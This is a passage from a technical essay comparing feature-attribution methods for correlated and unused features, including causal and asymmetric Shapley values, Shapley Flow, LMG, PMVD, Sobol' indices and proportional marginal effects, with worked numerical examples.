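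Even a perfect confidence interval for a feature's importance assumes a fixed list of features. In another of Gnasso's simulations, the model was $2x_1 + x_3$, and the unused feature $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The true conditional importance of $X_2$ was 1.28, and the test detected it in all 60 runs. Adding an exact copy of $X_2$ to the list would lower the true value to about 0.85. A confidence interval doesn't account for this change, because it measures only the uncertainty from having limited data.

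### Is the list part of the question?

Defenders of conditional scores can reply that the list of variables is part of the question. Dividing credit between $A$ and $B$ is a different task from dividing it among $A$, $B$ and $C$, so we should expect the answers to differ.

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) observes that many procedures for inferring causes also reach different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables a researcher uses. But Woodward assumes that some choices are better than others and looks for criteria for making them. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Woodward first defined causes relative to a chosen set of variables, then dropped this restriction for contributing causes, the most general notion. Something is a contributing cause if *some* set of variables shows that it is, so adding variables cannot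 make it stop being one. Conditional scores lack this stability, because adding another correlated column can always change them.

The reply is correct, but it means that anyone who reports a conditional score should justify the list. Sometimes there is a good reason for it. For example, a regulator could fix the list before any audit begins, which would make different banks' results easier to compare and stop banks from padding it. The regulator would still have to decide how to treat near-copies. One option is to credit causes before their effects, but that requires knowing the causal order. A score of $\tfrac16$ for a sensitive attribute would still partly reflect how many related columns the regulator had included.

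An analyst can also credit a proxy without depending on a list of variables. Learning applicant 1's race, with nothing else known, raises the expected loan score by 25 points, whatever other columns are listed. The dependence on the list comes from dividing a fixed total among the players, and an auditor who wants to know how much race reveals about the score doesn't need to divide anything. However, this number misses information that variables provide only in combination, as in the earlier example of the two coins. Shapley values capture that information because they average over coalitions, but the average depends on which other variables are on the list.

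## Indirect influence as a causal effect between features

Heskes and colleagues think an unused feature should get credit only if changing it in the world would change a feature the model uses. In the earlier stroke example, taking up exercise lowers a patient's blood pressure and hence their predicted risk, so exercise gets credit, as it does under the conditional convention. An applicant's surname might help predict their postcode, but changing the surname would not change the postcode, so the surname gets no credit, as under the interventional convention.

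### Causal Shapley values

The causal value function is the model's expected output after an intervention on the real features:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

Here $do$ means changing something in the world, such as how much the patient exercises, and letting everything that depends on it respond. Janzing and colleagues used the same expression for typing values into a program, where the other inputs don't respond. If the causal diagram has no loops, one can estimate the value by going through the features in causal order, giving those in $S$ the explained input's values and drawing each of the others from its distribution given its direct causes. The estimate is the model's average output over many such draws.

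Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. Suppose feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$, and let $R$ be the features that are still unknown. Then

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{S\cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\big],$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{S\cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_{S\cup i})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{S\cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\big].$$

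The direct effect is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is set to its value and the distribution of the unknown features is held fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result of the change in feature $i$. The two effects sum to the feature's total contribution, so averaging each over the orders in which features are added splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

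An unused feature has no direct effect, because its value never changes the model's output. If it also has no causal effect on the other features, its indirect effect is zero too, so it is a null player. An analyst can include any number of these features without changing any other feature's score. This removes much of the arbitrariness described in the previous section, since a surname no longer gets credit for predicting a postcode.

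A feature's credit still depends partly on which other features the analyst lists, because causes share credit with the features they act through. Suppose exercise completely determines fitness, fitness completely determines blood pressure, and the model uses only blood pressure. Exercise gets half the credit if the analyst lists only exercise and blood pressure, but a third if the analyst also lists fitness.

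### Four causal structures

The central example of Heskes and colleagues is the linear model from earlier, $f(x_1, x_2) = b\,x_2$, in which $X_1$ is unused and the expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is $r x_1$. Four different causal structures could produce the same data:

- Chain: $X_1$ affects $X_2$, as the season affects the temperature in a model of bicycle rentals.
- Fork: $X_2$ affects $X_1$. For example, a model of hotel bookings might use the season and ignore the temperature.
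- Confounder: a hidden cause affects both, as when a genetic predisposition leads to both obesity and sleep apnea.
- Cycle: each affects the other, as when obesity worsens sleep apnea and sleep apnea worsens obesity.

The methods can differ only when $X_1$ alone is known. In that case, the interventional value is 0 and the conditional value is $r b x_1$. The causal value is $r b x_1$ in the chain and the cycle, where setting $X_1$ changes $X_2$, and 0 in the fork and the confounder, where it doesn't.

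The table gives the score of the unused feature $X_1$, where $c = r b x_1$. The score of $X_2$ is $b x_2$ minus the score of $X_1$. The last two rows are asymmetric versions, which add causes before their effects.

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | $c/2$ | $c/2$ | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |
| Causal | $c/2$ | 0 | 0 | $c/2$ |
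| Asymmetric conditional | $c$ | 0 | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |
| Asymmetric causal | $c$ | 0 | 0 | $c/2$ |

In the earlier numerical example, with $b = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and the input $(2, 0)$, $c$ is 1.6. The causal score therefore equals the conditional score of 0.8 if $X_1$ affects $X_2$, but it is zero if a hidden cause affects both features instead.

Heskes and colleagues conclude that only the two causal versions give sensible explanations for all four structures. This conclusion follows if a score is meant to reflect effects in the world. In this example, the ordinary causal score matches one of the two conventions, depending on whether the unused feature affects the used one. With more features, it can differ from both, as the loan example will show.

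### Season and temperature

In the bicycle example, with invented numbers, suppose a model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree and ignores the season. The average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 5 in winter and 17 in autumn. On any day at 13 degrees, the prediction is 200 rentals below the model's average prediction.

| Method | Winter day: season, temperature | Autumn day: season, temperature |
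|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, −200 | 0, −200 |
| Causal | −500, +300 | +100, −300 |
| Asymmetric | −1,000, +800 | +200, −400 |

On the winter day, setting the season first lowers the expected prediction by 1,000, and setting the mild temperature then raises it by 800. Setting the temperature first lowers the prediction by 200, and setting the season then changes nothing. The causal score averages over the two orders, while the asymmetric score uses only the first. Both give 13 degrees a positive score in winter and a negative one in autumn, which matches how people would probably describe those days.

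Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern with a tree-based model of rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13 degrees, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. On both days, most of the interventional attribution went to temperature and most of the asymmetric attribution went to season, while the causal attribution was shared between the two features.

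The season was one of this model's inputs, so the comparison does not isolate an unused feature. The experiment also had no independent standard for how credit should be divided. Some conference reviewers of the paper by Heskes and colleagues found the experiment very sketchy, and the summary of their reviews included a request for complex cases in which the root cause should not get all the credit.

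### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. They keep the conditional value function but change how much each order of arrival counts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{features before } i \text{ in } \pi,\ \text{and } i) - v(\text{features before } i \text{ in } \pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of the features, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Unequal weights generally violate the symmetry axiom but preserve the others. The main version gives weight only to orders that place every known cause before its known effects. If we treat race as a cause of postcode and income in the loan table, race always comes first and gets 25 of the 30 points, income gets the other 5, and postcode gets none.

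Frye and colleagues argue that if one feature completely determines another, we may want to credit only the cause, which would also deal with duplicate columns. Kumar and colleagues say that if $C$ is a copy of $B$ and an effect of it, then $C$ gets zero and the other scores are the same as when $C$ is not listed. $C$ does get zero, but whether the other scores stay the same depends on the weights. Three orders of $A$, $B$ and $C$ put $B$ before $C$, and $A$ comes before $B$ in only one of them. With equal weights on these orders, the earlier example that returns 1 only if $A$ and $B$ are both 1 gives $A$ a score of $\tfrac5{12}$ and $B$ a score of $\tfrac13$, compared with $\tfrac38$ each when $C$ is not listed. The original scores are kept only if the order starting with $A$ gets half of the total weight.

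In an experiment on US census data, Frye and colleagues explained a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than \$50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including education and marital status. Sex had a small average score under the ordinary conditional convention but the largest of any feature under the asymmetric one, which attributed about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy to it. Features such as occupation and working hours also provide much of the information sex provides about income, and sex gets credit for that shared information only when it comes first.

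Frye and colleagues used the reverse order on two simulated sets of university admissions, adding department before gender so that gender got credit only for what it revealed once the department was known. In both sets, women applied more often to the more competitive department. This was the only reason that men did better in the first set, but in the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. Gender's average score was practically zero in the first set but not in the second. This test is useful for someone who accepts department as a legitimate reason for different outcomes, or what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable.

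### A link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric scores can change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent, equally likely binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected output is still one half after learning one feature, and learning both determines the output. If the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of $\tfrac14$. If the analyst now adds a causal arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the asymmetric scores use only the order with $X_1$ first. $X_1$ then gets 0 and $X_2$ gets $\tfrac12$, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

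The ordinary causal scores stay at $\tfrac14$ and change gradually as the link gets stronger. Neural networks trained on small samples of such data showed the same contrast. The objection is a good reason to be careful with asymmetric scores for features that interact. It doesn't apply to an unused feature that is independent of the others, because such a feature adds nothing in any order.

### Genes and tumour stage

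A recent medical application shows why someone might still want the asymmetric version. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) used data from 845 people with colorectal cancer to predict how long they would survive without a relapse. The features included gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. A random forest reached a C-index of 0.754, meaning that it ranked about 75% of comparable pairs of patients correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

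Leaving out the genes lowered the C-index only to 0.731, but this small drop may understate their importance because genes can affect the outcome through tumour stage, which stayed in the model. Van de Wiel and colleagues gave each feature a share of the improvement over guessing, first using ordinary conditional scores and then with genes always placed before stage.

| Feature | Ordinary | Genes before stage |
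|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |

The increase for the genes follows from an order the analysts imposed, so it cannot confirm that genes act through stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading asymmetric scores causally without further assumptions. They chose these scores over causal Shapley values partly because they did not know why the genes were correlated with features such as age. Causal Shapley values would have required them to decide whether such correlations came from a common cause or mutual influence.

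### The average of two causal stories

Rozenfeld argued, as described earlier, that the conditional scores of two features are the averages of their scores under two opposite causal stories. That argument used asymmetric scores, and the result does not hold for the causal scores of Heskes and colleagues. In the loan example without race, the causal scores for postcode and income are 17.5 and 12.5 if postcode affects income, and 5 and 25 if income affects postcode. Their averages are 11.25 and 18.75, halfway between the conditional scores of 12.5 and 17.5 and the interventional scores of 10 and 20. The averages fall halfway in any model with two features, because each causal story uses the conditional value for one feature and the interventional value for the other.

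Heskes and colleagues prove that the conditional scores equal the causal scores under a single causal structure, in which all the dependence between the features comes from mutual influence, as in the cycle. That structure may fairly describe obesity and sleep apnea, but it is absurd for race and postcode, because moving house does not change a person's race.

The averaging result shows that a conditional score does not generally measure the effect of changing a feature, unless the features influence each other in both directions. It does not refute the conditional convention as a measure of information.

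### Credit for links instead of features

All of these methods have to divide the credit for an indirect effect between the cause and the feature it acts through. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by assigning credit to the arrows in the causal diagram rather than to the features. In its opening example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, which make the pavement wet, but the model directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. The season gets no credit under interventional scores and all of it under asymmetric scores, even though turning off the sprinkler would change the prediction.

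Shapley Flow compares the explained input with a background case. It treats each arrow in the causal graph as a channel that carries a feature's value to whatever depends on that feature. At first, every channel carries the background value. The algorithm then follows paths from the root causes to the model, updating the channels one at a time, and credits each change in the output to every arrow on the path that caused it. It repeats this in different orders and averages the results.

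We can apply this to the chain with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ and $r = 0.8$. Suppose the explained input is $(2, 0)$ and every background value is 0. $X_1$ raises $X_2$ by 1.6, so other influences must have lowered it by the same amount.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ to the model | 0 |
| $X_1$ to $X_2$ | 1.6 |
| Other influences to $X_2$ | −1.6 |
| $X_2$ to the model | 0 |

The zero on the first row shows that the model ignores $X_1$, and the 1.6 shows how much $X_1$ affects the prediction through $X_2$. The arrows that enter the model carry the interventional scores, and those that leave the root causes carry the asymmetric ones. Each of these sets of arrows crosses a dividing line that Wang and colleagues call an "explanation boundary". The credit crossing any boundary adds up to the full difference in output, which is 0 here. Adding up the credit on all the arrows would count some influence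 more than once, because the same influence can pass through several of them.

Wang and colleagues also show that a causal reading of conditional scores can get the direction of an effect wrong. They trained a model to predict survival from the health records of 9,932 people and compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. Being older raised the predicted risk of death under both the interventional convention (a score of 0.1) and the asymmetric one (0.16), but the conditional score was −0.26, as if age were protective. The person's magnesium level suggested someone older than 40, so learning their true age after their magnesium level lowered the expected risk. The conditional score reasonably describes how this information changes the prediction, but not how ageing affects risk.

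*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* objects that Shapley Flow gives no credit for the part of a feature that does not come from its causes. However, Wang and colleagues capture this contribution in their health example by adding a separate source of noise to each feature. The newer method, DAG-SHAP, also scores arrows, then adds up the scores of the arrows leaving each feature. These totals add up to the difference in output.

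The main example for DAG-SHAP has a flaw. $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise with the same distribution, and the output is the larger of the two. At the input $(1, 2)$, causal Shapley values give $X_1$ a score of 0.75 and $X_2$ a score of 1.25, while DAG-SHAP gives them 1.5 and 0.5. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* presents the DAG-SHAP scores as correct because $X_1$ also acts through $X_2$. But the calculation starts from an output of 0 and then sets the noise to its average of 0.5 once $X_1$ is set, so $X_1$ gets credit for the noise. If the noise also started at 0, or if the starting point were the average output, DAG-SHAP would give both features the same score.

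### Splitting the score without a causal graph

Michiels and colleagues split each conditional score into the effect of entering a value and the effect of updating expectations. This split has the same form as the direct and indirect effects above, but it uses ordinary conditioning instead of interventions in the world, so it needs no causal graph.

Michiels and colleagues motivate the split with two settings in which the same model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In a court, $x_1$ is whether a person has reoffended, $x_2$ is their race, and the output predicts future offending. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate, $x_2$ is obesity, and the output predicts a heart attack. They argue that the convict needs to see that race played no direct part in the prediction, while the patient needs to know that losing weight could lower their heart rate and so their predicted risk.

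Suppose the two features are each 0 or 1 equally often, match in 70% of cases, and are both 1 for the person in question. The unused feature's conditional score is 0.1 in both settings, and all of it comes from updating expectations. The convict can see that the direct part is zero. But the patient can't conclude from the 0.1 that losing weight would help, because the score would be the same if a genetic condition caused both obesity and a high heart rate. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal relations are more intuitive than statistical ones, and suggest considering causal Shapley values or Shapley Flow when enough is known about the causes.

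### Where the graph comes from

The main drawback of the causal approach is that someone has to supply the causal relations. In the earlier example of the first loan applicant, with race listed but unused, suppose that postcode and income do not affect each other. Three causal accounts of race fit the same four applicants but give different causal scores.

| Causal story | Race | Postcode | Income |
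|---|---|---|---|
| Race affects both postcode and income | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Race affects postcode, and a hidden common cause links race and income | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Hidden common causes explain all the links | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The conditional score for race is 8.3 whichever story is true. An auditor who reports a causal score of 12.5 is therefore making a claim about how the city works, which the bank could dispute without disputing anything about its model. Setting someone's race also has no clear meaning, since changing it at birth, changing how landlords perceive it and changing a family's history could have different effects.

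Kumar and colleagues consider this kind of sensitivity a significant limitation of asymmetric scores, because the results depend on how much the analyst already knows about the order of causes. Frye and colleagues consider it a strength that analysts can use whatever partial knowledge they have, but they warn that incorrect causal information would negate the benefit and say that an expert should check it first.

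Heskes and colleagues ask only for a rough order of groups of features. In the bicycle example, the trend over time comes first, then the season, then the weather. For each group, the analyst must also say whether any remaining dependence comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. Giving this information is much easier than drawing every arrow, but the choice between the two explanations determines whether an unused feature gets zero or $c/2$ in the four-structure example.

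Some researchers try to learn the graph from data instead. *Causal SHAP* (2025), for example, also estimates the strength of the causal links and uses it to adjust the scores. Data on the features alone cannot always identify the graph. The four structures of Heskes and colleagues produce the same distribution, so telling them apart requires an experiment or further assumptions. Tests on simulated data can hide this difficulty because the true causal model can be supplied to the attribution methods, as it was in the main benchmark of *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026). An analyst would rarely have that model.

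Wang and colleagues reply that existing methods already make causal assumptions but leave them unstated. Heskes and colleagues make this precise by showing that causal scores equal interventional scores if hidden common causes explain all the dependence between features, and equal conditional scores if mutual influence explains all of it. Both assumptions are implausible for most datasets, so a rough causal graph based on real knowledge might well do better than either.

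This reply is convincing when someone uses the scores to predict what would happen if a person changed how they live. It doesn't apply when someone asks only which columns the program uses, or how much they can learn about the prediction from knowing whether a person exercises, because neither answer depends on whether exercise lowers blood pressure or is just more common among people whose blood pressure is already low.

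## The same dispute in regression and sensitivity analysis

Long before SHAP, people argued about whether a variable deserves credit for its correlations. Statisticians faced this question when they tried to divide a regression's explained variance among correlated variables, as did engineers studying computer simulations. Both groups found a way to give an unused variable zero credit without adopting the interventional value function.

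### Dividing R-squared

A linear regression predicts a target from a weighted sum of variables. R-squared is the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. If the variables are uncorrelated, each explains a separate part of the variance, and the parts add up to R-squared. If they are correlated, the amount a variable adds to R-squared depends on which variables are already in the regression.

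Suppose the target is $X_1$ plus noise. $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise each have variance 1, and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.8. $X_1$ alone explains 50% of the target's variance, $X_2$ alone explains 32%, and the two together explain 50%. $X_2$ therefore adds 32 percentage points if it enters the regression before $X_1$ and nothing if it enters after.

In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging a variable's contribution over all orders of entry. Statisticians call this measure LMG, after the three authors. In the example, it gives $X_1$ 34 points and $X_2$ 16, although the coefficient of $X_2$ is zero. In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping (2007) traces how other researchers reinvented the method under names such as "hierarchical partitioning" and "dominance analysis". Stufken noted in 1992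 that LMG is the Shapley value of a game in which a coalition's worth is its R-squared. LMG also gave $X_1$ its $\tfrac13$ in the earlier chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, although the best model doesn't use $X_1$.

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) represents the variance that each of two variables explains as a circle. LMG gives each variable the part that only it explains, plus half of the overlap. In the example, the circle for $X_2$ lies inside the circle for $X_1$, so $X_2$ gets half of the variance it explains.

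In 1960, Hoffman proposed multiplying each variable's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the target. This method would have given $X_2$ nothing, because the coefficient of $X_2$ is zero. The products also add up to R-squared, but according to Grömping, most authors rejected the method, mainly because a product can be negative.

The choice between Hoffman's measure and LMG closely matches the choice between the two conventions. In a linear model, Hoffman's measure is the covariance between a feature's interventional score and the prediction, divided by the target's variance. If the features are jointly normal, the same calculation with conditional scores gives LMG. The bank's model $11x_1 - 10x_2$, which gave one applicant interventional scores of 220 and −200, would have Hoffman shares of 1,100% and −1,000%.

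### The exclusion property

In *A Theory of Attribution* (2007), Barry Feldman objects that LMG can make a variable look important merely because it is correlated with variables in the true model. His exclusion property, proposed in 2005, applies the dummy axiom to linear regression by requiring that a variable with a zero coefficient get zero importance.

Feldman also wanted shares that are never negative, so he could not use Hoffman's measure. His alternative, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), averages the same contributions as LMG but gives some orders of entry more weight than others. If $V(S)$ is the variance that the variables in $S$ explain, the weight of an order $\pi$ of $p$ variables is proportional to

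$$\prod_{k=1}^{p-1} \frac{1}{V(\text{all}) - V(\text{first } k \text{ variables in } \pi)}.$$

Each denominator is the explained variance left to add after $k$ variables have entered. An order gets a large weight if its early variables leave little for the later ones to add. In the example, $X_1$ leaves nothing to add once it has entered, so the denominator is zero. Feldman handles this case by taking the limit as the coefficient of $X_2$ goes to zero. In that limit, the order with $X_1$ first gets all the weight, and the share of $X_2$ is zero.

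If both variables have nonzero coefficients, both get credit. The table compares the percentages of explained variance that the three methods assign to $X_1$ and $X_2$ when their correlation is 0.8.

| Target, apart from noise | Hoffman | LMG | PMVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 100, 0 | 68, 32 | 100, 0 |
| $2X_1 + X_2$ | 68, 32 | 57, 43 | 80, 20 |
| $2X_1 - X_2$ | 133, −33 | 80, 20 | 80, 20 |

With two variables, PMVD divides the explained variance in proportion to what each variable adds when it enters last. For $2X_1 + X_2$ these amounts are 1.44 and 0.36, a ratio of 4 to 1.

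### Is exclusion compulsory?

Grömping agrees with Feldman that the shares should add up to the explained variance and should not be negative, but she does not think exclusion is required. She finds it reasonable for prediction, because a variable with a zero coefficient contributes nothing once the others are available. She objects to it when the goal is to learn what causes the outcome, for example to decide where to intervene.

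Grömping compares two causal diagrams that lead to the same kind of regression, so an analyst cannot tell from the regression which one is right. In the first, $X_1$ affects the outcome only through $X_2$ and $X_3$, as exercise might affect the risk of a stroke only through blood pressure and weight. The coefficient of $X_1$ is zero, but Grömping sees no reason to require its share to be zero, because $X_1$ does influence the outcome. In the second, $X_2$ affects $X_1$, $X_3$ and the outcome, while $X_1$ affects nothing. For example, smoking stains people's fingers and causes disease, but the stains do not cause disease. Here she finds a share of zero far more reasonable.

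Grömping therefore prefers LMG for causal questions and describes its tendency to even out the shares of correlated variables as a precaution against uncertainty about the causal structure. Like the conditional scores of two features, the LMG shares of two variables average the results for the two possible causal directions. In the example, crediting causes first would give $X_2$ 32 points if it causes $X_1$ and none if $X_1$ causes it. LMG gives it 16, which is a reasonable compromise for someone who considers both directions equally likely but is wrong under either one. Her argument supports not imposing exclusion more strongly than it supports using LMG.

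She is also cautious about using either measure to plan interventions. Changing one variable can change its correlations with the others, so the effect on the outcome's variance may be unexpected. If a detailed causal model is available, she considers it far more useful.

Exclusion can also make estimates less stable. Grömping simulated regressions with four variables, repeating each set-up 500 times. When the variables were positively correlated, PMVD estimates varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG estimates, although PMVD was very stable for variables with zero coefficients. In an example with real data, Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, explained fertility in 182 Swiss provinces using five variables, including education and army examination results. Both methods ranked education first, but PMVD gave it a larger share than LMG did and gave examination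 results a much smaller one.

### Sobol' indices and Shapley's joke

Engineers use sensitivity analysis to find out how uncertainty about a simulation's inputs affects its output. Two standard measures for an input $X_i$ are its first-order and total Sobol' indices:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

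The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that we expect to remove by learning $X_i$ alone. The total index is the share we expect to remain if we learn every input except $X_i$.

In the earlier example of two coins, the output is 1 when exactly one lands heads. Each coin has a first-order index of 0, because knowing it alone doesn't help, and a total index of 1, because the output is completely uncertain without it. Neither pair of indices adds up to 1. Art Owen proposed in 2014 to divide the variance with the Shapley value instead, using

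$$v(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

as the worth of a set of inputs. The resulting "Shapley effects" are $\tfrac12$ for each coin. When inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices.

Shapley effects extend LMG to nonlinear models and summarize conditional scores over a population. The variance of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$ equals its covariance with $Y$, so an input's Shapley effect is the covariance between its conditional score and the output, divided by the output's variance. Shapley effects therefore have the same problem with unused inputs.

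Iooss and Prieur (2017) worked out the simplest case in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. The simulation returns $Y = X_1$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. $X_1$ determines the output, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. Given only $X_2$, the expected output is $rX_2$, so $v(\{2\}) = r^2$. $X_2$ adds $r^2$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is the average, $r^2/2$.

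| Index | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Values for $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | $1$ | $r^2$ | 1, 0.64 |
| Total | $1 - r^2$ | $0$ | 0.36, 0 |
| Shapley effect | $1 - r^2/2$ | $r^2/2$ | 0.68, 0.32 |

Researchers in the field call the credit for the absent input "Shapley's joke". *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) gives "correlation distortion" as another name.

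Iooss and Prieur point out that the two Sobol' indices together explain the result. The total index of zero shows that one can calculate the output without $X_2$, and the first-order index of $r^2$ shows that $X_2$ still carries information about the output. The Shapley effect combines these facts into one number, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether the simulation uses $X_2$.

### Proportional marginal effects

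Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended Feldman's method to nonlinear simulations. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) start with all the inputs known and remove them one at a time. After each removal, one measures the share of the output's variance that the remaining inputs leave unexplained. This share is the total Sobol' index of the group removed so far. The weight of a removal order $\pi$ of $d$ inputs is proportional to

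$$\prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{1}{S_T(\text{first } k \text{ inputs removed in } \pi)}.$$

The most weight goes to orders that first remove inputs the simulation does not need. When some indices are zero, Herin and colleagues replace them with a small positive number and let that number shrink to zero.

They prove that every input in the largest set the simulation does not need then gets exactly zero, and that every other input gets a positive share. In the case $Y = X_1$, the shares are 1 and 0 unless the inputs are perfectly correlated. If the output is $X_1 + X_2$ and an unused third input has correlation $r$ with $X_1$, the Shapley effects are $\tfrac12 - r^2/4$, $\tfrac12$ and $r^2/4$, while the PME are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0.

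It matters that the weights depend on the variance lost when inputs are removed. The Shapley value is the same whether one counts what a group of inputs explains by itself or what is lost without it, but the result of a proportional rule is not. If one divided the variance of $Y = X_1$ in proportion to what each input explains alone, the ratio would be 1 to 0.64, and the absent input would get 39%, more than its Shapley effect of 32%.

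The proof assumes that no input is an exact function of the others. Suppose $X_2$ always equals $X_1$, as with the bank's two income records. Removing either record then loses no information, and PME, like the conditional convention, gives each half the credit even if the program reads only one. PME's shares jump from 1 and 0 to $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ when the correlation reaches 1, whereas Shapley effects approach equality gradually.

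### A coefficient of 0.001

The difference between the two rules is not limited to inputs that a model ignores completely. Cho and Joseph consider the model

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001\,x_3,$$

where each input has variance 1, $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$, and $X_2$ is independent of both.

| Input | Coefficient | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.298 | 0.500 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
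| $X_3$ | 0.001 | 0.2028 | $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |

$X_3$ gets about two thirds as much credit as $X_1$ under the Shapley rule, although its coefficient is a thousand times smaller. Almost all of this credit comes from the correlation, because the Shapley effect of $X_3$ would still be 0.2025 if its coefficient were zero.

This example shows a weakness in a simpler remedy, which is to set the shares of unused inputs to zero and calculate Shapley effects for the rest. An input with a coefficient of 0 would get nothing, while one with a coefficient of 0.001 could get a fifth of the credit. Anyone who thinks an unused input should get zero presumably also thinks a barely used one should get very little. PME behaves this way, as long as the inputs are not exact functions of one another.

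Exact zeros are harder to obtain from data. Herin and colleagues tested PME on a standard nonlinear function with an added unused input. They could run the function as often as they liked and draw from the true conditional distributions, and the unused input got zero at every correlation they tried. This is expected because redrawing an unused input never changes the output.

They then tried a model of a robot arm with four segments, estimating the indices from the nearest neighbours of each case in a fixed sample of 2,000. The output was the distance from the shoulder to the tip of the arm. None of the eight inputs got a PME of zero, which they found reassuring because the formula includes all eight. But the shoulder angle does not affect the output. Their formula measures each later angle from the previous segment, so changing the shoulder angle rotates the whole arm without changing the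 distance. The true PME of the shoulder angle is therefore zero, but its estimated PME was 4.9%, higher than the 4.2% and 2.4% for the lengths of the last two segments.

Cho and Joseph designed their own measure, proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME), for data like these, in which estimated indices are rarely exactly zero. PRIME applies PME to the variables kept by the selection step described earlier. Cho and Joseph prove that keeping an unneeded variable does not change the true shares, although dropping a needed one can. Selection also reduces computation. Going from 20 variables to 5 cuts the number of subsets to evaluate from about a million to 32.

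### Giving up additivity

PMVD and PME give an unused variable zero credit by changing the rule for dividing credit while keeping the same value function. They average the same gains in explained variance as LMG and Shapley effects, computed from the same conditional expectations, and change only the weights given to the orders in which variables are added.

Shapley's uniqueness theorem implies that any rule other than his breaks at least one of his axioms, and PME breaks additivity. Suppose a simulation has two outputs, $X_1$ and $X_1 + X_2$, and the inputs again have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The outputs have variances of 1 and 3.6, or 4.6 in total. If an engineer applies the PME rule to each variance separately and adds the shares, $X_1$ gets $1 + 1.8 = 2.8$. Applying it to the total instead gives $X_1$ about 3.07. The Shapley rule gives $X_1$ 2.48 either way.

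Feldman explains why a rule of this type must lose additivity. Under additivity, the weights of the orders can't depend on the worths of coalitions, but PMVD and PME use that dependence to put unused variables last. The asymmetric Shapley values described earlier also reweight the orders, but they keep additivity because their weights don't depend on the worths. If exercise affects strokes only through blood pressure, the asymmetric version puts exercise first and credits it with everything it reveals about blood pressure, while PME gives it no credit.

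Feldman also proves a theorem that makes the choice between LMG and PMVD explicit. He shows that, among rules that average contributions over orders, only the Shapley rule and the proportional rule meet three conditions on the weights. One condition is that adding a factor that doesn't interact with the others must not change the relative weights of their orders. One gets the Shapley rule by also requiring that a factor that contributes in at least one order must contribute in some order with positive weight, and the proportional rule by requiring exclusion instead. So an analyst cannot use the theorem to decide whether a proxy deserves credit, because choosing between the two rules requires assuming the answer.

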